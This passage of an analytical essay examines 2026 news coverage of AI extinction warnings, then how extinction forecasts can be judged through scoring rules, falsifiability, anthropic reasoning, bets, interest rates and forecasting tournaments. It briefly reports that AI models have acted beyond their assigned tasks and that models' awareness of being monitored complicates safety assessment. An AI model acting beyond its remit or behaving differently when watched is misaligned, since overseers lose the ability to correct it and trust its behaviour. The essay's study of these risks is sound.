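The articles were often more careful than the headlines. Nolan kept "I personally think", and Axios' later report on the extinction debate included the phrase "in his view". Gaydio included Hubinger's statement that the risk from present models is low.

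Coverage of dissent varied more. The only opponents in Axios' first report were unnamed critics who accused the companies of hype, and no scientist argued that the danger is small. Scribner, writing for the same outlet that day, quoted both Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. Their views show how wide the disagreement is, but not where most researchers stand between them. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) contrasted scientists who backed the warning with the Pentagon, which rejected it. AFP interviewed Hussein Abbass, who objected to the percentages themselves.

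Editors can also remove dissent after a reporter has included it. A later AP story covered ways AI might wipe out humanity, including an unstoppable disease and a nuclear war. The radio station WGAU ran it as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), on a web page with two titles. The title in the browser tab ends with "and their skeptics", but the title that appears when people share the link ends with "that researchers say could put humanity at risk". Claims Journal, a publication for people who work in insurance, also left the sceptics out of its title, *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026).

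The biggest gap in the coverage is the lack of reasons for the 10% figure. Axios told readers that the warnings were impossible to validate, and Scribner told them that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Both statements are fair, but neither article reports asking Hubinger how he arrived at his number. Axios instead argued that insiders see models the public has not seen, so it would be "reckless not to take them seriously". That is a better reason to listen to insiders about what unreleased models can do than to trust their estimate of whether much later systems will kill everyone. Veiga offered some evidence by describing cases in which AI models had acted beyond their assigned tasks, but these cases support concern about AI control in general rather than any particular percentage.

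Even without a scientific method, a reporter could have asked Hubinger how likely he thinks superintelligence is by 2036, how likely it would be to escape control, and what would make him halve his 10% estimate. His answers would still have been guesses, but readers could have seen which guess the estimate depends on most.

### When a survey becomes what "experts" believe

A survey doesn't rely on one person's hunch, but headline writers have to shorten survey results too, and they often leave out the question the experts answered.

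AFP reported in March 2025 that many researchers disagreed with AI company leaders who expected machines to outstrip people soon. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, ran a version of the story as *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025). Its caption says that over three-quarters of respondents to a survey thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people. A respondent could think this and still agree with the company leaders about timing, because AGI might arrive soon through a new approach. The answer also doesn't show whether respondents thought AGI would be dangerous. In another copy of the story, by Barfield, the caption attributes the survey to the AAAI, an American association of AI researchers, and says that "scaling up" large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, was unlikely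 to produce AGI. That claim is narrower, since not every current approach relies on language models alone.

The Australian trade publication IDM gave a somewhat alarming headline, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, to its article on a study published in June 2026 by two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative. In late 2025 the groups asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasoning, and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030.

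The MIT study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute set its threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and its expert panel gave an AI-related catastrophe of that size a 0.3% chance by 2030. The two results may be compatible, because AI-assisted fraud could meet the MIT definition without killing anyone. IDM gives that definition in its first paragraph, but someone who sees only the headline, in a year full of extinction warnings, could easily be misled.

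IDM's article also states that an earlier tournament, held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, put the chance of extinction from AI this century "near 3 per cent". That was the domain experts' median. The article omits the superforecasters' median, which was 0.38%, about an eighth as high. Readers therefore can't tell from the article's single figure that the two groups disagreed, which was one of the tournament's main results.

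### Are the warnings marketing?

Axios summarises two reasons critics suspect a commercial motive. Frightening claims raise a company's valuation, because a product that could end the world must be powerful. They also invite regulation, which large companies can afford to follow more easily than small competitors. When Hubinger posted, Anthropic was weeks from an IPO that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took his post for a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, by Ball, calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. The suspicion predates the IPO, since researchers in AFP's 2025 story saw the companies' claims about imminent AGI as marketing spin.

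One reply is that the speakers' views are old. Axios notes that influential figures in AI had said much the same for years, and Lichtenberg makes the same point about Coxon. A 2026 IPO can't have caused Hinton's worry in 2023, though it could explain why a company lets its employees say such things in public. The age of the views also doesn't rule out commercial interest in general, because AI companies were looking for investors long before 2026.

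Defenders also point out that speaking up has cost people money. Winnerman treats the shares Coxon gave up as proof of how strongly Coxon believes what he says, though we can learn little from this about colleagues who stayed.

Coxon replies that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press. If so, this counts against the marketing theory, since a company using fear to sell would want its executives to sound more frightened in public than in private. Axios' reporters offer some support for Coxon's claim, writing that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded "increasingly spooked" over months of conversations. But neither Coxon nor Axios names these people, so outsiders can't check what they said.

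Keverenge (2026), in *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat*, describes the darkest warnings in Anthropic's prospectus as part of its pitch to investors. But American law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose the main risks, and investors can sue over serious omissions. Anthropic also makes admissions in the filing that are a poor advertisement. According to The Straits Times, it says that it is unclear whether its spending on safety will pay off, and that its models' unexpected behaviour and awareness of being monitored make their safety hard to assess. Still, lawyers tend to include even remote dangers in such documents, so the warnings aren't strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect a catastrophe.

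A commercial motive wouldn't make the warnings false, but it matters more here than for a claim outsiders could test, because the public has to rely mostly on Hubinger's honesty and judgement. The replies to the marketing charge give good reason to believe that some speakers, especially Coxon, are honest. They don't address the speakers' judgement, which also matters because honest people can be wrong about the future.

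Defending the speakers' sincerity also makes their employer look worse. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport takes Hubinger at his word and treats his post as a threat rather than a warning. Hubinger did not threaten anyone, but if he means what he wrote, he is helping a company build something he thinks has at least a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. He would presumably answer that others would build it anyway, and less carefully.

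### What the coverage does to its audience

Americans were already uneasy about AI when the warnings spread. The Megyn Kelly Show's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 70% of adults were more worried than excited about AI. Roughly two-thirds said it poses a high risk to society, and a similar share opposed a data centre near their home. The article appeared two days after Coxon's post and called the poll recent, so most or all of the interviews probably took place before he wrote it. That makes the poll a poor guide to the effect of his warning. A "high risk to society" can also mean lost jobs or fraud, and Axios reports that Americans were growing more negative about AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic.

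Some critics worry that extinction stories draw attention away from harms AI is causing now. Shendruk makes this argument, citing the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reported cases of harm or near harm. In one, scammers used faked videos of the Canadian prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. Such cases show that present harms are real, but not that people care less about them after reading about extinction.

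Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more throughout.

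This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that one fear pushes out another in a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about weeks of heavy coverage like that of September 2026, because the participants saw only headlines in a survey. It also doesn't show whether extinction crowds out other subjects in newsrooms and parliaments, where space and time are limited. Darren Jones, for example, cited Hubinger's comments when he called for an international treaty on AI, and we can't tell from a survey of readers what he would have written about that week if Hubinger hadn't made them.

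## Why can't an extinction forecast be scored like a weather forecast?

If Hubinger's figure was close to 10%, he expected people to still be here in September 2036, when his ten years run out. Their survival wouldn't show that he was wrong, though many of them will say it does. One dry day doesn't show that a 10% chance of rain was wrong either, but people can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rained across hundreds of other forecasts. Nobody has hundreds of extinction forecasts to count. People have proposed substitutes, including bets and bond prices, but these mostly measure something else.

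### How forecasters earn a score

The simplest test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster gave rain a 30% chance on 200 different days, it should have rained on about 60 of them. If it rained on 120, the forecaster was saying 30% when the chance was closer to 60%, though no single day could have shown this. Good calibration isn't enough, because in a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

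Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. They grade each forecast by *f*, the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, set out two of them:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)²

logarithmic score = ln *f*

A perfect forecast scores 0 on both rules. The worst forecast scores 2 on the Brier rule and minus infinity on the logarithmic rule. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance. If it rains, *f* is 0.7, so the Brier score is 0.18 and the logarithmic score is −0.36. If it stays dry, *f* is 0.3, and the scores are 0.98 and −1.20.

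Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 70% and says so can expect an average Brier score of 0.42. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen it to 0.50. The rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens, they can recover from the Brier penalty, but not from the logarithmic rule's score of minus infinity. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic rule for existential risks, partly because it distinguishes better between small probabilities.

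### One trial, and only one outcome to score

Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance in the coming decade and another gives it 0.38%. The second figure is the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100, from the 2022 tournament, so applying it to a decade is only an illustration. The table also includes a third person who says 0%.

| Forecast of extinction | Brier score if people survive | Logarithmic score if people survive | Logarithmic score if they don't |
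|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | −0.105 | −2.3 |
| 0.38% | 0.00003 | −0.004 | −5.6 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |

Survival has a probability of 0.9962 if the second person is right and 0.9 if the first is, so it favours the second by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.11 to 1. Someone who began the decade thinking that each was equally likely to be right would end it giving the second person about a 52.5% chance. Extinction would be much stronger evidence, favouring the first person by 0.10/0.0038, or about 26 to 1, but nobody would be left to record it.

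A forecast of 0% gets the best possible score in every future where someone survives to score it. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore say 0%, whatever they believe. This means that scoring rules that are normally proper, in that forecasters expect to score best by reporting their true beliefs, are no longer proper for extinction. The logarithmic rule gives a 0% forecast a score of minus infinity if the event happens, which would normally deter forecasters from making one, but after extinction nobody would be left to apply the penalty.

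The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry about the opposite incentive. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters who are unsure will report the higher end of their range because the logarithmic rule punishes underestimates so severely. That could happen with rare events that people survive, but after extinction nobody would be left to penalize a forecaster who had underestimated the risk. Karger and colleagues mention scholars who would deliberately punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, but they reject the idea because it would mix advocacy into what should be a measure of accuracy.

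More trials would help, but it would take a great many. To favour 0.38% over 10% by 20 to 1, people would have to survive 30 decades. Smaller probabilities are harder to tell apart. Each trial without the event favours 0.1% over 1% by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1, so reaching 20 to 1 takes

ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 330 trials.

At one trial per decade, 330 trials would take 3,300 years. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and the risk stays the same, as with repeated throws of one die. The arrival of superintelligence would not resemble this, because we could infer little about the danger in its thirtieth decade from the danger in its first.

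Earning trust by forecasting other rare events would be very slow, as a thought experiment by Narayanan and Kapoor shows. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. For the truthful forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule. Their forecasts differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%, and only slightly on those, so luck on all the other events hides the difference.

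These huge numbers depend partly on the set-up, because the two forecasters answer different questions and 99% of the questions don't help tell them apart. If both forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand events would be enough to distinguish them under the logarithmic rule. People could therefore catch a forecaster who habitually exaggerates small everyday risks. But the best-known track records contain few such questions. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the American intelligence tournaments that made superforecasters' reputation used questions whose outcomes experts had judged 10 to 90% likely. They add that nobody had tested whether the same methods produce good forecasts of very rare disasters.

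Karger and colleagues propose rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, which gives a quick score, but only against other people's opinions.

### Is the claim falsifiable?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was impressed by the contrast between Einstein's theory and Freud's. Einstein's theory implied that massive bodies deflect light, which was very improbable under the physics of the time. The theory would have failed if astronomers had not observed this deflection in 1919. Freud's followers could explain any behaviour, so no behaviour could count against his theory. Popper also wanted scientists to say beforehand which observations would refute their theory.

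By this standard, "AI will kill everyone by the end of 2036" is a good prediction because anyone alive in 2037 can refute it. It resembles a scientific law as Popper understood it, since observation can refute it but never verify it, although here the reason is that no one would be left to observe the result. Hubinger's claim is different because a 10% chance is compatible with both extinction and survival.

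Popper knew that all probability statements have this problem, including those in physics. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, so no run of heads strictly contradicts the claim that it is fair. His solution, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2019), was that scientists should ignore a freak result they can't reproduce, but if they can reproduce the deviation, they must accept that "the probability estimate is falsified". Mayo adds that a single observation rarely refutes even a claim without probabilities. For example, biologists once believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, the material of genes. Research on kuru, a fatal brain disease, and related diseases suggested that a protein alone could be infectious, but the finding became convincing only after it kept recurring and experiments had transmitted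 infection to animals.

Anyone who doubts that a coin is fair can toss it again, but nobody can repeat an extinction or a decade of survival, so nobody can ever use Popper's rule to refute Hubinger's estimate of 10% or a sceptic's 0.01%.

The estimates still have observable consequences. Tomorrow's weather can't refute a 10% chance of rain either, but the forecast depends on pressure readings and a model that people can check today. An extinction estimate similarly depends on beliefs about when superintelligence will arrive and whether its developers can control it. Someone whose 10% estimate comes almost entirely from the chance of superintelligence arriving before 2036 should lower it if progress has stalled by 2034. Critics charge that particular theories of AI doom make no early predictions, but that complaint applies to those theories and not to extinction forecasts in general.

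A speaker can also meet part of Popper's demand by saying in advance which observations would halve or double the estimate. Others could then see whether the speaker responds to evidence, though the 10% estimate would still not be refutable.

Popper thought that unfalsifiable theories, though unscientific, could be enlightening and had sometimes helped people understand the world. Huang and Abbass may be right to call the percentages unscientific in Popper's sense, but that alone is no reason to ignore them.

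### What survivors can learn from surviving

Humanity's long record of survival may be less reassuring than some people think, because nobody could have looked back on a history in which humanity died out.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that scientists underestimate natural dangers because they can only study a past that people survived. For example, if 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption over a million years, about 500 would have one. If people had a 10% chance of surviving an eruption, they would survive on about 50 of those planets. That would leave 550 planets with anyone to study the rocks, and 50 of them, or 9%, would show signs of an eruption. Scientists who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error is larger for deadlier events, and if an eruption always killed everyone,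 scientists would never find signs of one, however common eruptions were. The paper's term for the events this effect hides from us is the "anthropic shadow".

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas replies that the shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. He compares the argument to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. If you catch only large fish, you can't infer how many small ones are in the pond, because the size of the holes doesn't depend on the number of small fish. But the existence of scientists does depend on how often volcanoes kill everyone, so their existence is evidence that such eruptions are rare.

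The evidence from survival outweighs the anthropic shadow. Suppose the people of one planet look back over 22 periods of a million years each and find two eruptions, a frequency of 1 in 11. The true chance per period could be either 1 in 11 or 1 in 2. Among planets whose people survive, finding just two eruptions is about 15 times as probable if the true chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as probable if the true chance is 1 in 11. Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to 1, so these people can trust their geological record.

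Thomas also imagines a Martian watching Earth from a safe distance. Unlike people on Earth, the Martian could have observed human extinction, but both know the same facts about the eruptions and should draw the same conclusion. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point with a nonlethal catastrophe that may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky would have a similar record to interpret, even though they could have survived to see a green one.

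Thomas's argument seems stronger, though he expects disagreement about one step, which concerns how to reason when you don't know which observer you are. If he is right, survivors in 2036 may count their survival as evidence for a lower risk, but only by a ratio of 1.11 to 1. Humanity's survival until now is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has yet lived alongside one. Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with dangers that leave traces on Earth, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but superintelligence has no past record for the shadow to bias.

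### Betting on the end of the world

Economists often prefer bets to surveys because people who bet against their own beliefs expect to lose money. But an ordinary prediction market can't show how likely people think extinction is. A contract that pays $1 if everyone dies is worthless even to someone certain of extinction, who could never spend the dollar. A contract that pays $1 if people survive is worth almost as much to a pessimist as to an optimist, if both care only about money they can spend after the deadline.

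A market on the prediction site Manifold, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, lets users bet on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who has long predicted that AI will kill everyone, would then admit that he was wrong. The market excludes extinction by resolving as "N/A" if every human dies within two years of that automation.

The economist Bryan Caplan found a way round this by paying the pessimist, Yudkowsky, first. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), he gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date. He would also win, but could not collect, if someone deliberately used an AI under human control to end the world.

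The bet reveals little about either man's probability of extinction, even though it is well defined. The economist Scott Sumner commented that it was just a loan, and asked whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 2% a year above inflation. He would owe the bank about $129 in 2030 if the world survived, and nothing if it didn't. That would be a better deal for him than Caplan's, whether he put the chance of extinction at 1% or 99%. Caplan himself calls the deal primarily a bet that interest rates after inflation stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. He also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay.

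Yudkowsky warned readers not to take the bet as a strong statement of his beliefs. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky therefore joked that he would exploit Caplan's luck by having him bet that the world would survive.

A commenter on Caplan's post described an older bet that would reveal more. The commenter said they had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built an unaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept only if he thinks the chance of both is below 1%. The commenter doesn't win if the world survives because superintelligence never arrives. But accepting the bet at these odds doesn't fully show that someone expects superintelligence to be fatal, since a person who thought superintelligence very unlikely could also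 accept.

In 2026, Caplan made a second bet on his original terms, with Greg Colbourn, another AI pessimist. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500 plus inflation if the world is still there on 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Colbourn is in effect paying interest of more than 18% a year above inflation, a worse rate than on many ordinary loans, so he probably also wants to show that he means what he says.

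Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, which he thinks people who took their own pessimism seriously would obviously do. This argument has some force against someone who is nearly certain of extinction within a few years. It has much less against someone who puts the chance at 10%, because they would have to live with the debts in the other 90% of cases. People who hope to prevent extinction also have reason to plan for the futures in which they succeed, when they would still have to repay what they borrowed.

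Bets work better when both sides expect to be around to settle them. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At these 4-to-1 odds, a bettor who cares only about expected winnings breaks even at a 20% chance of winning. Even this figure is slightly imprecise, because $240,000 would matter less to the winners if everyone had become much richer. But people will know who won and learn something about how fast AI is changing the economy.

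### Can interest rates reveal what investors expect?

Bond investors have trillions of dollars at stake, so their trades are harder to dismiss than a bet between two people, which may be a joke or a gesture. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates should show whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead by then. Both groups would save less and borrow more, which would push real interest rates up. But real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so either investors did not expect such AI within that time or they were badly mistaken.

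In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of doom + γ × yearly growth,

where γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year. If every investor came to share Hubinger's view, with a figure of exactly 10%, ten-year real rates would rise by only about one percentage point. If γ is 1, growth of 15% a year would add 15 points. Low rates are therefore fairly good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they reject a 10% chance of extinction, because rates can easily move by a point for reasons unrelated to AI.

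In their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues tested the theory across countries and found that real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth has been faster. This supports the argument's claim about growth. Nobody can run the same test for extinction, because no country has ever expected it while others did not.

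*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured how yields, or returns, on US government bonds changed around 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when five leading AI developers released major models. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. They should have risen if investors saw each release as a step towards either explosive growth or extinction. In the paper's economic model, investors responded to an average release by lowering their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.13 percentage points, by expecting slower growth, or by doing some of each.

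The first explanation is hard to believe on its own. Fifteen such reductions add up to about two percentage points, so unless the estimate rose again between releases, investors would have had to start 2023 believing that the yearly chance of such an outcome was at least 2%. Lower expectations of growth seem more plausible. So does other economic news that happened to arrive around the same dates, since there were only 15 releases.

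Andrews and Farboodi also show why interest rates could never isolate the risk of extinction. The extreme outcome in their model is either "doom", in which everyone dies, or "bliss", in which AI makes everything so plentiful that nobody needs savings. Bonds are useless to their owners in both cases, so a rise in the chance of either has the same effect on prices. They hope to use riskier assets, such as shares, to separate expectations of ordinary growth from expectations of an extreme outcome, but that wouldn't distinguish doom from bliss.

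Interest rates could also rise without anyone fearing extinction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before advanced AI arrives because they expect wealth to be especially valuable afterwards. In the model, this competition raises rates well before any breakthrough. Expectations of AI could also lower rates, because people who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or put them out of work may save more as a precaution.

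*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly made more of what people already buy, they would have little reason to save for it. But someone who expected AI to bring treatments that add decades to life might save a lot to afford them.

Bond prices reflect only beliefs that investors can profit from. A trader who thinks the market underestimates the risk of extinction can bet on interest rates rising. But the bet pays only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings, so a trader who expects sudden extinction with no scare beforehand has nothing to gain from it.

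## What numbers do surveys and forecasting tournaments give?

Markets and bets reveal little about how likely people think extinction is, so researchers mostly ask people directly. Typical answers range from far below 1% to 25%. The answers differ partly because people disagree, but also because researchers asked different kinds of people different questions, most of which were about something other than extinction alone. The main exception is a 2022 tournament in which skilled forecasters and specialists spent months estimating the chance that AI kills nearly everyone.

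### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, and only about 30 of them counted as domain experts on the AI questions. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also forecast global catastrophes, defined as events in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

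The participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth they could read another team's summary of its arguments and revise their forecasts again. Each team also wrote down the main reasons for high and low estimates.

To encourage good arguments as well as good forecasts, the organisers offered bonuses to participants who gave persuasive reasons and also accurately predicted what others would forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, gives another purpose in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He wants a record of how beliefs about existential risk change, similar to the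 regular surveys of professional forecasters that economists have used to track expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. Such a record would be useful even if nobody could say which forecasts were right.

### Paying people to predict each other

For forecasts about 2050 and 2100, the organisers couldn't wait for the outcome before paying participants, so they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own forecast and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Someone might put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% but expect a median of 0.5% from the superforecasters and 4% from the experts. The organisers would score the 0.5% and the 4% against the actual medians.

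Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the conclusions of other careful people, in the hope that they will study the question carefully themselves. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions whose answers became known. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is encouraging, but a well-informed person could largely work out the answers in the experiment. If everyone shares the same mistake about superintelligence, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting that mistake.

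In the tournament, people who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts tended to give lower probabilities of extinction. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports medians for the top fifth of each group on this measure. For extinction from AI by 2100, the top 16 superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top five experts had a median of 0.24%, about a twelfth of the median for all AI experts.

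The superforecasters' higher scores are weak evidence that the best forecasters are the least worried. Those scores came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so part of their advantage may be that they know their colleagues. Five experts are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

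### What the two groups predicted

The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. For a global catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The two groups' forecasts for nuclear war were much closer.

Both groups expected most of the risk to come later in the century. The superforecasters gave extinction from AI a one-in-a-million chance by 2030 and a 0.03% chance by 2050, which leaves more than nine-tenths of their risk for the second half of the century. The experts gave 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050. Both groups made their last updates by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their forecasts don't account for any later developments in AI.

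The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but they thought nuclear weapons much less likely than AI to kill everyone, with a median of 0.074%. Dividing the medians suggests that they gave an AI catastrophe about an 18% chance of ending in extinction and a nuclear one less than 2%. These are rough estimates, because the same person need not be at the median for both questions. One possible reason for the difference is that a hostile AI might seek out survivors.

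The teams disagreed about that point. Some argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others gave reasons like Greenblatt's, such as that an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing its goals, and added that it might need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive this century.

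That second disagreement might explain much of the gap between 0.38% and 3%, so the institute later asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI in the same people's tournament forecasts. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate.

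However, the follow-up question, as the post quotes it, was about human extinction from any cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1%, and the median for experts of all kinds was 6%. If participants took the follow-up question literally, the assumption of AGI may have barely changed their estimates. More likely, many of them had AI in mind and did raise their estimates, but the quadrupling doesn't reliably measure how much.

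Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters still wanted to put resources into reducing the risk from AI. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when they had to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on these risks yet.

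The estimates behind the medians also vary widely. If we leave out seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates for extinction from AI run from about one in a million to 37%. Almost any public statement about the risk therefore agrees with some participant's estimate.

### Few minds changed

Months of discussion did little to narrow the disagreement between the two groups, although participants could earn money by persuading others. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds much.

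In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format, in which they argued in written threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One had spent 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for feedback and forgotten most of the details by the time it came. Another had wanted calls so that people could examine each other's assumptions. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

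The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement takes extinction from AI very seriously, and those experts may have joined because they already thought the risk was high, or they may have picked up that view from friends. The 3% figure is the median for a few dozen specialists who were willing to spend months on such questions, and it may differ from what AI researchers in general believed.

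Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear war. Knowledge of AI can't explain this, because it is little help in estimating the chance of a nuclear exchange. General attitudes probably matter, such as how fragile people think civilisation is or how far they trust arguments about things that have never happened. A few months of discussing AI would not easily change such attitudes.

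The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with a smaller study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which brought together sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and domain experts who were concerned about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other. Poor comment threads therefore can't fully explain why such disagreements persist, although the institute had picked these people because they disagreed.

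### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Their estimate for AI was higher than the superforecasters' and slightly lower than the experts'.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute asked people for odds in the form "1 in X" instead. It first gave them ten examples for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from AI was now 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than 2%. The median for extinction from any cause fell even more, to 1 in 15 million.

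These answers imply very different views of the world. Someone who says 2% thinks human extinction from AI this century is 6,000 times as likely as a given person being killed by lightning, while someone who says 1 in 30 million thinks extinction is 100 times less likely than such a death.

Most people probably have no number in mind for the risk of extinction. They may feel that it is possible but very unlikely, and then choose a number that seems to fit. On a percentage scale, 2% seems very unlikely, but when the question gives the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning, people may choose odds of one in millions instead. Earlier surveys had a similar problem. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes a 2015 study in which the lowest available answer was 1 in 100, labeled "No chance, almost no chance". A person who thought the risk was one in a million would have had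 to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.

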